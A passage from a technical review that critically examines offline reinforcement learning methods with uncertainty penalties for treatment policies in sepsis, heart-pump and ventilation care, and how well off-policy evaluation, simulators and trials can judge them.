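The reasoning is sound, but the results on real patients are only a weak test of it. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the 0.047 gap between MOPO and MBPO is only about half a standard error, while CORMPO leads MBPO by 3.4 standard errors and SVR by 1.9. These standard errors reflect only the randomness of training, because every run used the same patients and the same twin.

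In a second experiment, Tumay and colleagues tested the effect of noise directly. They generated 5,000 six-hour courses in the twin, using a policy that had learned there by trial and error. They trained each method once on these data and once on the same data with random noise added to 80% of the transitions. The table shows the physiological reward in the twin without the added noise.

| Method | Trained on clean data | Trained on noisy data |
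|---|---|---|
| MBPO (no penalty) | 1.108 ± 0.028 | 1.064 ± 0.031 |
| MOPO | 1.059 ± 0.113 | 0.947 ± 0.094 |
| CORMPO | 1.224 ± 0.105 | 1.223 ± 0.106 |

MOPO lost 0.112 and MBPO lost 0.044, which fits the explanation, but these losses differ by only about one standard error. The evidence from noisy data alone is stronger. MOPO was 2.6 standard errors behind MBPO there, so its penalty probably did harm on that data.

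It is less clear whether the proposed explanation for MOPO's poor result is right. If the added noise is the same at every pump level, it raises MOPO's penalty by roughly the same amount for each level. When every course lasts six hours, this shouldn't change which option scores highest. The noise would mislead MOPO only if some well-recorded pump levels had noisier outcomes than others, and the experiment didn't create such differences. A badly chosen λ could also explain the poor result. The paper lists the tuned weights for CORMPO but none for MOPO.

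CORMPO's score fell by only 0.001 when noise was added to the data, but the two runs used different versions of the method. On the clean data, the clinical weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.5 and 0.3, and λ was 0.005. On the noisy data, both clinical weights were zero and λ was 0.08, sixteen times as large. Choosing the settings again after adding noise makes a small drop more likely.

On the noisy data, where both clinical terms were switched off, CORMPO is MBPO plus a density penalty. It scored 1.223 against MBPO's 1.064, a lead of 3.2 standard errors. This is the cleanest evidence for the penalty in the paper, but the patients were simulated, and Tumay and colleagues again chose λ in the simulator that produced the scores.

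On the real patients, λ was so small that moderately rare treatments were barely penalised. A combination with a density 22,000 times below the threshold has u = 10, so its penalty is only 0.05. Combinations much further from the records would be penalised more. CORMPO's reward also depended on the density estimator. It fell from 0.687 to 0.516 when a normalising flow replaced the kernel estimate, which put it below the clinicians' reward and only about one standard error above MBPO's.

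### Five density estimators on the same patients

Tumay and colleagues used the same 379 patients and the same twin in their 2026 follow-up study, whose density formulas an earlier section explained. They dropped the clinical reward terms and the bonus for common treatments. The resulting method, GORMPO, is MBPO with a penalty between 0 and λ at each step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the penalty. They trained each method ten times, up from five.

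GORMPO earned a higher reward than MBPO with two of the estimators, the neural differential equation and the normalising flow. Both also beat CORMPO and MOBILE, which penalises disagreement between models about the value of the next state. But no method did best on all three clinical measures:

| Measure | Best method | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological reward | OGSRL | Changed the pump level often and weaned little |
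| Fewest large level changes | CORMPO | Weaned little and earned a lower reward |
| Weaning score | GORMPO with a normalising flow | Earned a lower reward than with the neural differential equation |

The reward and the weaning score conflict, because turning the pump up can stabilise a patient but is the opposite of weaning. MOBILE, for example, had a reward of 0.589 but a weaning score of −0.434. Each increase in pump level during a stable hour counts as −1, so MOBILE must have turned the pump up in at least 43% of stable hours on average, which the reward alone does not show.

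On the pump data, the variational autoencoder and the diffusion model gave penalties of about zero throughout training, and Tumay and colleagues blame this for the lower rewards of the resulting policies. On Hopper, the diffusion model kept the penalty near its maximum. Designers who choose an estimator by type alone can therefore end up with practically no caution or nearly uniform caution, and would have to check the actual penalties to find out which.

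GORMPO limits its penalty with a tanh function. Tumay and colleagues report that this gave much better rewards and weaning scores than an unbounded linear penalty.

To choose λ, they tried six values in the twin, judging each by 100 simulated courses from a single training run. They gave MOBILE and SPOT, a method without a dynamics model, the same number of tries, which makes the comparison fairer than in the first study. Results on the pump data changed little with λ. But they again used the same twin to help choose λ and to score the final policies, and it had been trained on the same sparse records.

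The λ chosen this way is far too small for the method's theoretical guarantee, which requires λ = γcC. Here c is the largest possible total reward, r_max/(1 − γ), and C is the model error allowed per unit of penalty. With hourly rewards of up to 2 and γ = 0.99, γc is 198. The neural differential equation used λ = 0.2, so C is about 0.001. Because the penalty never exceeds 1, the L1 distance between the predicted and true probabilities would have to stay below about 0.001 for the guarantee to hold, even for combinations that no patient ever had.

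The theorem allows the model an additional fixed error, but it multiplies that error by 19,800. An error of 0.01 would lower the guaranteed value by 198, when the best possible total is 200. The guarantee therefore gives no practical assurance about these policies, and all the evidence for them comes from the twin. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated evaluation limits what they can conclude about clinical safety.

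Both studies received funding from Abiomed, which makes the pump and employs one of the researchers. This is a reason to want an independent replication. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same patients because the records aren't public, although the first study's code and synthetic data are.

### Does better detection give better policies?

Tumay and colleagues also asked whether an estimator that better recognises unfamiliar cases leads to a better policy. On the pump data, the neural differential equation ranked first in both detection and reward. But the detection test was small, with 400 records based on five patient courses, and the normalising flow gave the best weaning results without being the best detector.

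A broader test used three simulated robots, with between 22% and 27.5% of the records discarded, all from one region of actions and rewards, to imitate the gaps in clinical data. The table shows scores for MBPO with and without the penalty, on a scale where an expert scores 100. The last column gives the range for the other three generative estimators.

| Robot | Best detector | No penalty | With best detector | With the others |
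|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Variational autoencoder | 63.7 | 89.9 | 80.3–86.0 |
| Hopper | Normalising flow | 4.8 | 10.0 | 2.3–14.1 |
| Walker2d | Normalising flow | 3.2 | 10.1 | 3.4–8.2 |

On HalfCheetah, using any of these penalties mattered more than which one was used. The diffusion model was the worst at separating familiar from unfamiliar cases but still raised the score to 85.7. On the other two robots, every version failed, so we can learn little about useful policies from the ranking there.

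Tumay and colleagues then added the density penalty to MOBILE, which already had its own penalty. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the best detector again gave the best policy, but by only 1 or 2 points. Using the neural differential equation lowered the average score on Walker2d from 116.0 to 49.2, and scores varied greatly between runs.

Hopper was the exception, where the flow detected best but its policy scored only 95.5. Tumay and colleagues suggest that more pessimism helps when the dynamics are uncertain. But a single failed run could account for the exception. The other three generative estimators all scored about 113, and two runs at about 113 and one at 61 would produce the flow's average and standard deviation.

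The best detector gave the highest reward on three of the four data sets, and Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally leads to better policies, which seems plausible as a tendency. They also acknowledge that density measures coverage, not the accuracy of the dynamics model. Their density describes the next state together with the treatment, so it can't distinguish two patients who arrive at the same next state from different starting points. If the model wrongly predicts that a very sick patient will look normal an hour after the pump is turned down, that combination of state and treatment may be common in the data, so the penalty would be close to zero.

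### A constraint in place of a penalty

OGSRL, which Yan and colleagues published in 2025 and applied to sepsis, keeps the policy near the data without subtracting anything from the reward. As Tumay and colleagues describe it, the method uses a classifier to decide whether a combination of state and treatment has support in the records, and limits how much the policy may leave the supported region. In general form, the problem is:

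maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the policy's value in the learned model, D(π) is its expected cost for leaving the supported region, and d is the limit on that cost.

In the three-dose example, suppose the high dose counts as unsupported and d is 5% of patients. The model still predicts that the high dose always works, so the planner gives it to 5% of patients and the medium dose to the rest. About 82% become stable, compared with 83% if d is zero. A planner with a weak penalty would give the high dose to everyone, and only 60% would become stable.

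The limit d is easier to interpret than λ because it doesn't depend on the units of the reward. A clinician can say how often a policy may try something unfamiliar, but would struggle to say how many points of reward a unit of log density should be worth. The two approaches are closely related. A common way to solve the constrained problem is to subtract a multiple of the constrained quantity from the reward and raise the multiple until the policy meets the limit, which amounts to a penalty with an automatically chosen weight.

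A constraint, like MOReL's threshold, makes no distinction among supported treatments. The pump study can't show whether this matters in practice. OGSRL's version earned more reward than GORMPO with the neural differential equation, but the two use different planning methods as well as different forms of pessimism.

### POLAR on simulated patients

POLAR, introduced earlier as a method for policies that depend on a patient's whole history, provides a more direct test because Zhang and colleagues ran it with the penalty switched off. It fits a separate dynamics model for each decision, so the effect of a second dose can differ from that of a first. It then subtracts cΓ from the reward, where Γ is an upper bound on the L1 distance between the estimated and true probabilities. For a linear model,

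Γ = min{2, 2C₂ × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)}

The square root is the linear penalty described earlier, C₂ depends on the noise and the number of measurements, and 2 is the largest possible L1 distance.

The policy starts by choosing every treatment with equal probability. At each round, the program calculates the penalised Q-values of the current policy and updates the probabilities:

new π(a | h) ∝ old π(a | h) × exp(ηQ(h,a))

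Here h is the patient's history and η is a step size. The policy shifts gradually towards treatments with high penalised values. For example, if ηQ is 0.1 higher for one treatment than another in every round, the first becomes about seven times as likely as the second after 20 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the bound is the average of Γ along the courses the best policy would produce, so single-policy coverage is enough. The other part comes from the limited number of rounds and from approximating the Q-values. The bound applies to the final policy, which is the one a hospital would use, whereas many earlier results covered only the average policy over all of training.

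Zhang and colleagues show that, for the linear model, the number of patients needed to keep the loss below ε grows like K⁴/ε², where K is the number of decisions, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Going from 3 decisions to 14, the average for a sepsis stay, would take about 470 times as many patients. A Gaussian process can describe more complicated responses, but it generally needs more data. With one plausible level of smoothness (ω = 10 in their notation), halving the error takes roughly 16 times as many patients.

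Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with three decisions, two possible treatments at each and a reward at the end. The simulated clinicians chose the better treatment with probability 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55. The data sets had between 50 and 20,000 patients, and each experiment was repeated 100 times. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could calculate how good each policy really was.

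At p = 0.95, every penalised version beat the version with c = 0 at every sample size. With 50 patients, only two or three receive the worse treatment at a given decision, so its estimated effect depends largely on chance. At p = 0.55, about 22 of 50 receive it, and small penalties or none worked best. Large penalties did harm, especially with few patients. At p = 0.75 and 200 patients, c = 50 did best of the five settings, ahead of both c = 0 and c = 100. As the number of patients grew, the results for different values of c became more similar, because Γ shrinks and the penalty with it.

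This is good evidence that caution helps when records are narrow. But in all three settings, the clinicians chose the better treatment more than half of the time, so a penalty that pulls the policy towards their habits usually pulls it towards the better treatment. If p had been 0.05, the records would have been just as narrow, but the clinicians would usually have chosen the worse treatment, and a large penalty could have kept the policy on it. Zhang and colleagues argue that p = 0.95 resembles medicine because clinicians' decisions are often close to optimal. That is reasonable for many conditions, but a study of new treatment policies is supposed to test whether it is true.

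### POLAR on sepsis records

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 16,265 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 43 measurements per state and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They kept only the first three decisions for each patient. The reward at each decision was the negative of the SOFA score and did not directly include survival, so the policy was trained to reduce organ failure early in the stay. The dynamics model was a Gaussian process, which also supplied Γ.

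They trained on half of the patients, evaluated on the other half by reweighting the recorded courses, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Penalties of c = 5, 10 and 20 all gave higher estimated values than c = 0 throughout training. The estimate was highest at c = 20 and lower at c = 50. Because only c changed, the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, which few clinical studies do.

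The estimates are less secure than the design. Three decisions with 25 options each allow 15,625 treatment sequences, almost twice the number of patients in each half. If a policy always picked one treatment, and clinicians gave that treatment 20% of the time at each decision, only about 65 of the 8,132 test patients would have followed the policy throughout. POLAR's policy spreads its choices over several treatments, which helps, but a penalty also moves the policy towards common treatments, which changes how many patients support its estimate. The 200 splits reuse the same patients, so they can't replace a new data set.

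Zhang and colleagues also picked c = 20 as the best setting using the same estimates they report as its results, though they recommend choosing c by cross-validation in practice. The choice again departs from the theory, which sets the weight at each decision to the largest total reward still possible. SOFA runs from 0 to 24, so if the reward was the raw score, the weights for the three decisions should be 72, 48 and 24. The best setting was below all three, and c = 50 was too cautious.

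A comparison of doses gives the policy some support. Clinicians gave low vasopressor doses at the first decision and higher ones later, and POLAR at c = 20 followed a similar pattern. One other method, Q-learning without a dynamics model, recommended doses at the first decision that Zhang and colleagues consider dangerously high. But they show POLAR's doses only at c = 20, so a reader can't tell whether the penalty removed dangerous recommendations or the policy would have avoided them without it.

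### Which comparisons test the penalty?

Several of the comparisons change only the penalty, while others change the reward, the dynamics model or the planning method at the same time.

| Comparison | What changes besides the penalty | Result | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR with and without penalty, simulated patients | Nothing | Better with narrow records, no better with varied ones | True value |
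| POLAR with and without penalty, sepsis | Nothing | Better at c = 5 to 20 | Reweighted records |
| CORMPO and MBPO, noisy simulated data | Nothing | 1.223 against 1.064 | Digital twin |
| GORMPO and MBPO, pump patients | Nothing | Higher reward with two of the five estimators | Digital twin |
| MOPO and MBPO, pump patients | Nothing | 0.373 against 0.420 | Digital twin |
| CORMPO and MBPO, pump patients | A term against large level changes | 0.687 against 0.420 | Digital twin |
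| POLAR and MOPO, sepsis | Use of history, type of model, planning method | Higher for POLAR | Reweighted records |

In comparisons where only the penalty changed, adding one usually helped, but it had to be of a suitable kind and size. MOPO's penalty gave no benefit on the pump data, and POLAR's made results worse when it was large and the records were varied. Only the first row uses known outcomes, and those are for simulated patients with two treatment options.

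POLAR's lead over MOPO is much weaker evidence about penalties, since both methods use a penalty. Zhang and colleagues attribute MOPO's poor results partly to the fact that it uses a single dynamics model for all three decisions. The chemotherapy study mentioned earlier has a similar problem. It mixes CQL, MOPO and the behaviour policy, so a good result wouldn't show which of the three was responsible.

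For CORMPO on real patients, separating the effects of the two penalties would take two more sets of training runs. One would keep the penalty on large level changes and set λ to zero, and the other would keep the density penalty and set λ₁ to zero. The penalty on large level changes could well account for much of the 0.267 gain, because a policy that rarely makes large changes keeps the simulated patient in the conditions that the twin predicts best.

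## Can a cautious policy be judged from past records?

Most scores for penalised policies on clinical problems come from off-policy evaluation. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) present a data set of insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive-care patients. They call off-policy evaluation the de facto standard for judging safety and efficacy, because prospective clinical trials are scarce, but warn that it may systematically hide poor behaviour. Thin coverage makes this more likely, because the patients needed for an evaluation are the ones missing from the planner's data.

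### Four ways to estimate a policy's value

Importance weighting, the method behind the "reweighted" estimates in earlier sections, uses only the outcomes of real patients. Each patient's weight depends on how much likelier the recorded treatments would have been under the new policy π than under the clinicians' own pattern π_b:

w = product over all steps of π(a | s)/π_b(a | s)

Ordinary importance sampling adds up the weighted outcomes and divides by the number of patients. Its estimate is right on average if the records cover every treatment the policy would give and the probabilities are correct, but the estimate can vary enormously from one set of records to another. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total of the weights instead, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Both methods need π_b, which researchers usually have to estimate. If the estimated probability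 is 5% too low at each of 12 steps, the patient's weight will be 85% too high.

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a network on the recorded steps until its predictions satisfy

Q(s,a) = r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over the treatments that the new policy would give in the next state, s′. Unlike Q-learning, which uses the highest Q-value in that state, fitted Q-evaluation doesn't favor overestimates. But if no patient in s′ received the policy's treatment, its Q-value is a guess, and that guess affects the Q-values of earlier states.

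One way to evaluate a policy is to run it on patients simulated with a learned dynamics model and average the results. The model's one-step errors add up over the simulation, as they do in planning.

Doubly robust estimates combine predictions with weights. For a single decision, the formula is

estimate = predicted value + average of w × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

The second term uses data from real patients to correct the prediction. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is accurate on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. Over many steps, the correction applies at each step, and the weights again multiply together.

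All four methods struggle with the three-dose example, in which the planner gave everyone the high dose because four out of four patients had done well on it. Suppose we judge that policy on 100 new patients. Clinicians gave the high dose to 4 in 504 patients, so there is a 45% chance that none of the 100 received it. The true chance of success is 0.60, but the estimates would then be:

| Method | Estimate for the high dose |
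|---|---|
| Ordinary importance weighting | 0, because every weight is zero |
| Weighted importance sampling | None, because it divides zero by zero |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.86, if the network continues the trend from the low dose (0.80) to the medium dose (0.83) |
| Simulation in the planner's model | 1.00 |
| Doubly robust, using the planner's predictions | 1.00, because the correction is zero |

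A single patient on the high dose wouldn't help much. If that patient did badly, weighted importance sampling would give an estimate of 0 and the doubly robust estimate would be −0.26, which is impossible for a probability.

### Fourteen patients in a thousand

Longer courses of treatment make the shortage much worse. Suppose a policy always gives the same treatment in the same state, and its choice matches what clinicians did at 70% of steps. If matches at different steps are independent, the chance that a patient's treatment matches at all 12 steps is 0.7¹², or about 14 in 1,000. The other 986 patients get a weight of zero, because each received at least one treatment that the policy would not have given. Some versions of the method weight each reward only by the decisions before it, but that doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end.

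| Agreement at each step | Patients per 1,000 who match for 12 steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 90% | 282 |
| 95% | 540 |

A cautious policy is easier to judge from past records because more patients were treated as it recommends. If a penalty raises the policy's agreement with clinicians from 70% to 90% per decision, about twenty times as many patients match it over twelve decisions, assuming agreement is independent between decisions. But the policy also has less room to improve on usual care.

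The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

Fourteen patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 14, so the typical error at a survival rate of 80% is about 11 percentage points. Ten patients, one with a weight of 50 and nine with a weight of 1 each, have an effective sample size of 1.4. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends that studies report the effective sample size along with several estimators, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines.

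An estimate can mislead even when its effective sample size is large. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are straightforward cases, in which clinicians agree with the policy at 90% of steps, and 500 are contested cases, in which they agree at 50%. Average agreement is still 70%, but now about 141 patients match the policy at every step, and there is a nearly 90% chance that none of them is a contested case. The effective sample size is then about 141, but the estimate describes only the straightforward half of the patients. If the policy would save 95% of the straightforward cases and 60% of the contested ones, its true survival rate is 77.5%, but the estimate would be about 95%.

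The rest of the time, usually one contested patient matches the policy. That patient has a weight of 4,096, compared with 3.5 for each straightforward patient, so they account for 89% of the total weight. The estimated survival rate is 99% if that patient survived and 10% if they died. Researchers often cap such weights. A cap of 100 would cut the patient's share to 17%, but contested patients, who make up half of all patients, would then be heavily underweighted. It would help to report how sick the matching patients were compared with everyone else.

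Some newer methods keep their policies close to clinicians' choices, partly for this reason. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), Pei, Bo and colleagues trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among the usual 25 sepsis treatments. The model proposes N candidates, and a separate network picks among them, mainly by estimated value. A treatment that the model would propose 1% of the time can be chosen at most N% of the time, so N limits how far the policy can depart from usual care. On held-out MIMIC-III patients, the doubly robust estimate for this policy was 0.214 reward points above that for clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation was consistent with this. The policy also needed fewer capped weights than one that always took the highest-valued treatment.

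Pei and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the language model's proposals doesn't guarantee that the records cover every selected treatment. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker support than it seems, because both rely on value predictions learned from records with the same gaps. Zhao advises using agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, not as a reason to ignore the assumptions they share.

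### When the planner and the evaluator make the same mistake

A simulator fitted to the same records as the planner's model is likely to be wrong in the same places. In the three-dose example, a second model of any architecture would learn from the same four successes and also predict that the high dose always works.

Suppose the errors of the planner's model and of a second model used to evaluate its plans average zero across all plans, have the same spread and have a correlation of ρ. If the planner picks a plan that its own model overrates by 20 percentage points, the second model will typically overrate it by about 20ρ points. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 18 points, so the evaluation would miss nearly all of the planner's error. With a correlation of zero, the evaluation would be right on average. Nobody can measure ρ for rare treatments without knowing their true effects.

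A September 2026 review of digital twins and offline learning for heart pumps objects that testing a policy in the simulator that optimised it cannot provide independent confirmation, according to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). Tumay and colleagues had this problem with their heart-pump simulator, which they fitted to the same patients' records as the policies.

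Fitting the second model to different patients from the same hospital removes one source of shared error, because a lucky run of four successes is unlikely to appear in both sets of records. The models can still share errors caused by gaps in both sets, or by assumptions such as the straight-line dose response that made all five models' predictions wrong in an earlier example.

Data from another hospital help most if its clinicians treat patients differently, because a hospital that follows the same guidelines probably has the same gaps. If the other hospital gave the high dose to 50 of 500 patients, the estimated success rate for that dose would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 24 if only four patients had received it. Zhao adds that a policy may fail elsewhere because staffing or documentation differs, and that external tests should also cover different time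 periods, clinical protocols and levels of resources.

What a test at a new hospital shows also depends on what researchers carry over to it. Pei and colleagues reused their language model unchanged at an independent site, but they refitted the numerical parts on local data and evaluated only the vasopressor level there. They therefore tested whether the approach works elsewhere, but did not test the finished policy there.

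A mechanistic simulator predicts a patient's response from physiological equations. Its errors come mostly from wrong equations or parameters, so they should have less in common with the planner's errors. An equation in which a vasopressor's effect levels off would immediately expose the mistake of assuming that the effect keeps rising in a straight line. But someone still has to set the parameters for very sick patients on unusual doses, and there is also little evidence for those.

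Some simulators mix the two approaches. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) combines simplified physiological equations with a neural network that corrects them, and fits the result to MIMIC-III. Each patient's model is trained only on that patient's course, so if the patient never had a high dose, the simulated response to one depends on the equations and the network's extrapolation. MedGym allows a fair comparison of algorithms, including CQL, because offline methods learn from data generated in the simulator and then treat simulated patients there. A high score in MedGym is not evidence that real patients would benefit.

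### When random doses score better than clinicians

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much the assessment of a sepsis policy depends on the evaluation method. They used MIMIC-III with the usual four-hour steps and 25 treatments. They compared ten policies on nine measures in 13 patient groups, with three rewards and five training runs, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. These evaluations are far from independent because they all use the same data set.

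The table shows results for a reward based on NEWS2, an early-warning score. Each step subtracts between 0 and 1 point depending on how ill the patient is, and death subtracts another point, so values nearer zero are better. The patients' actual average under their clinicians was −4.39. DQN is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network and no pessimism, and BCQ considers only treatments similar to the recorded ones.

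| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 ± 0.41 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 ± 0.01 | −0.14 ± 0.04 |
| CQL | −4.10 ± 1.43 | −0.71 ± 0.05 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 ± 0.04 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 ± 0.01 |

Random doses scored higher than CQL, IQL and the clinicians under weighted importance sampling. Random doses of vasopressors are very unlikely to be better than an intensive-care doctor's choices, so the estimate is probably wrong. Luo and colleagues treat a naive policy scoring above the clinicians as a sign that the evaluation may be unreliable.

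The doubly robust estimates look even less plausible. All of them are far above the −4.39 that patients actually averaged, and giving everybody the maximum dose of both drugs ranks second. The two methods also give conflicting results on pessimism. For the same patients and reward, weighted importance sampling puts CQL well ahead of IQL, while the doubly robust estimate puts IQL ahead. Three quite different policies (no drugs, BCQ and one that alternates between doses) have the same weighted estimate of −4.58, probably because the same few patients dominate all three estimates.

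With a reward based only on survival, the learned policies generally beat the naive ones, and CQL came first most often, so the evidence above does not show that learned policies are worse than random ones. With a reward based on SOFA and lactate, imitating clinicians came first more often than any learned policy. CQL also did well among patients whose NEWS2 score improved quickly but fluctuated a lot, with an estimate of −1.90 against −3.41 for their clinicians. But this is one of twelve subgroups, and nobody could identify its members when treatment began, because membership depends on how the illness later developed.

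Luo and colleagues also looked for the causes. Their estimates of the clinicians' treatment probabilities tended to be least accurate where the probabilities were small, and small probabilities produce the largest weights. Temperature scaling pushed more of the estimates towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger. For the survival and SOFA rewards, the value network's large errors were concentrated among its high predictions, which are also the ones that make a policy look good.

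Practice has changed only partly since then. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still reports weighted importance sampling and doubly robust estimates for its sepsis policies, although it also tests the method in a simulator. Sun and Tang, as described earlier, set a minimum effective sample size. Frost and Harris checked fitted Q-evaluation against the rewards that patients actually earned under their clinicians, and found a good match. This check is useful, since the dexmedetomidine study described earlier would have failed it. But it tests the network only on treatments that clinicians gave, and the estimates for CQL and IQL depend partly on other treatments.

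### Benchmarks where the true outcome is known

Researchers can test an evaluation method in a simulator by running the policy there and comparing its actual score with the estimate. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) presents a simulator for long-term care. Each simulated patient has a hidden disease state that affects which of 16 treatments will work. The policy receives only the patient's symptoms, which overlap between states. The aim is to reach remission without adverse events.

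In one study, researchers generated eight unrelated diseases and simulated a clinical trial of each, with 131,072 courses of treatment. Treatments were drawn at random, favouring those that work better on average. The researchers trained several methods on these data and tested each trained policy on 1,000 new simulated patients. CQL did best overall, but DQN, IQL and, to a lesser extent, a fourth method also beat a rule that imitates a sensible clinician who can't see the hidden state.

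CQL is essentially DQN with a penalty added, so comparing the two comes close to testing a penalty on its own. CQL scored better when measured by true outcomes, which is evidence for conservative value estimates. DQN earned more reward than IQL but caused more adverse events. Hargrave and colleagues attribute this to DQN's tendency to overestimate future rewards, which pessimism should correct.

The conditions were much better than in a hospital, though, because the data set for each disease was more than seven times as large as the AI Clinician's whole cohort and random assignment spread the treatments widely. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that the advantage over standard care doesn't appear to extend to the moderate or small data sets typical of healthcare, which suggests that pessimism didn't make up for having fewer patients.

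Hargrave and colleagues also tested five methods of off-policy evaluation: four versions of importance weighting and one that predicts values directly. Several performed inadequately, even though the treatments came from a simulated randomised trial, which should make evaluation easier than with hospital records. The team concludes that researchers can't trust these methods to predict a policy's performance accurately in long-term care.

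That seems to conflict with Tang and Wiens, who found that fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies well in a sepsis simulator. The two studies tested somewhat different things, because estimates can rank policies correctly and still be far from their true values. Hidden disease states may also explain part of the difference. EpiCare's patients can have the same symptoms and need different treatments, whereas Tang and Wiens's simulator has 1,440 distinct patient states. Real patients are probably more like EpiCare's in this respect.

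Other benchmarks are less informative about pessimism. *DTR-Bench* (2024) offers four simulated treatment problems, and *ICU-Sepsis* turns real sepsis records into a table of transition probabilities. Both allow exact scoring, but Wang and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists neither as supporting learning both from fixed records and by trial and error. *ICU-Sepsis* also warns against using its results to guide medical practice. Researchers can use its table to check whether an estimator recovers the value the table implies, but the table's probabilities for rare treatments come from very few patients.

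### Why resembling the policy is not the same as following it

The insulin and ventilation studies described earlier also tested whether patients did better when their care happened to resemble the policy's advice. A more recent example is a study of VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings. It appeared in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. VentPilot learned from recorded patient courses by offline reinforcement learning and also took account of specialists' preferences. According to Nonalgorithmic, the developers used data from 3,002 patients to build it, 283 in Seoul for internal validation and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic for external validation.

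Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic, after weighting to adjust for differences between patients. Separately, fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over clinicians, but it measured reward rather than days.

An advantage of this size can appear even if the advice has no effect. Suppose there are 100 patients with mild lung disease, who will have 20 ventilator-free days whatever the settings, and 100 with severe disease, who will have 10. Clinicians follow the usual settings for most mild cases, so 80 of those patients receive care that resembles the policy. Severe cases need more improvisation, so only 30 of those patients receive such care. The patients whose care resembled the policy then average 17.3 ventilator-free days and the others 12.2, a difference of about 5 days.

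Weighting removes this difference if the records measure severity well. Part of it remains if a clinician changed the settings because of something the records captured poorly, such as how hard the patient was working to breathe. Resemblance can also result from a good outcome. If a patient deteriorates on the third day, clinicians have new reasons to depart from standard settings, which lowers the match for the whole stay.

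The external result is somewhat more reassuring because it comes from a larger group in another country, but the same kind of bias can occur in both hospitals. The comparison also can't test pessimism, because it compares every patient with a single policy. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and impact.

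### What has been tried on patients

Zhao's review describes a field with many policies but little evidence about interventions. Fan and colleagues reach a similar view of medical world models and call for prospective studies in several hospitals, with outcomes that matter to patients.

RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for type 2 diabetes, was tested in 16 patients in a 2023 trial with no control group. Their average blood glucose fell, but glucose often falls in hospital as staff adjust diet and medication. The trial therefore couldn't show how much of the improvement was due to the system, or whether any caution built into it made a difference.

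Prospective evidence is easier to collect when a wrong decision does little harm. Zhao points to HeartSteps, research on phone-based support for physical activity that helped to establish "micro-randomised" trials. In these trials, researchers randomise whether a person receives a prompt at each opportunity. They therefore know the exact probability of every decision, and for short-term effects they need to match only one decision instead of twelve. But these studies often measure an immediate change in behaviour, which may not lead to better health. Nor could anyone randomise vasopressor doses so freely.

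For riskier treatments, Zhao recommends moving in stages from simulation and external validation to silent deployment, then limited decision support and finally a controlled trial. In silent deployment, the system makes recommendations for current patients that their clinicians never see. This can reveal delayed data or implausible doses, but it can't show benefit because patients still receive the treatment their clinicians chose, which brings back the matching problem.

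A trial tests the policy as clinicians use it. They may accept, change, delay or ignore the recommendations, which affects how many patients the trial needs. As calculated earlier, distinguishing survival rates of 83% and 80% takes about 2,600 patients per group. If clinicians follow only half of the advice and the benefit also halves, the rates are 81.5% and 80%, and the trial needs about 10,800 patients per group.

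Testing the penalty itself would require assigning patients to policies that differ only in λ. A hospital could hardly justify including a policy with no penalty, but it could compare two values of λ that its clinicians consider reasonable. It would make sense to randomise only the patients for whom the two policies recommend different treatments, since the rest would receive the same care either way.

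## Which errors does an uncertainty penalty miss?

An uncertainty penalty lowers the estimated value of a treatment when few records support it. It offers no protection when the records are plentiful but misleading. One common cause is hidden confounding, in which something missing from the record affects both the treatment clinicians choose and how well the patient does.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

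In an invented example, 10,000 patients with low blood pressure have identical records. Half of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that clinicians notice but don't record. These patients are sicker, and clinicians give 80% of them a vasopressor, compared with 20% of the others. The drug raises survival by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| Patients | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
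|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal skin | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 4,000 | 3,600 (90%) |
| Mottled skin | 4,000 | 2,600 (65%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| All, as recorded | 5,000 | 3,550 (71%) | 5,000 | 4,200 (84%) |

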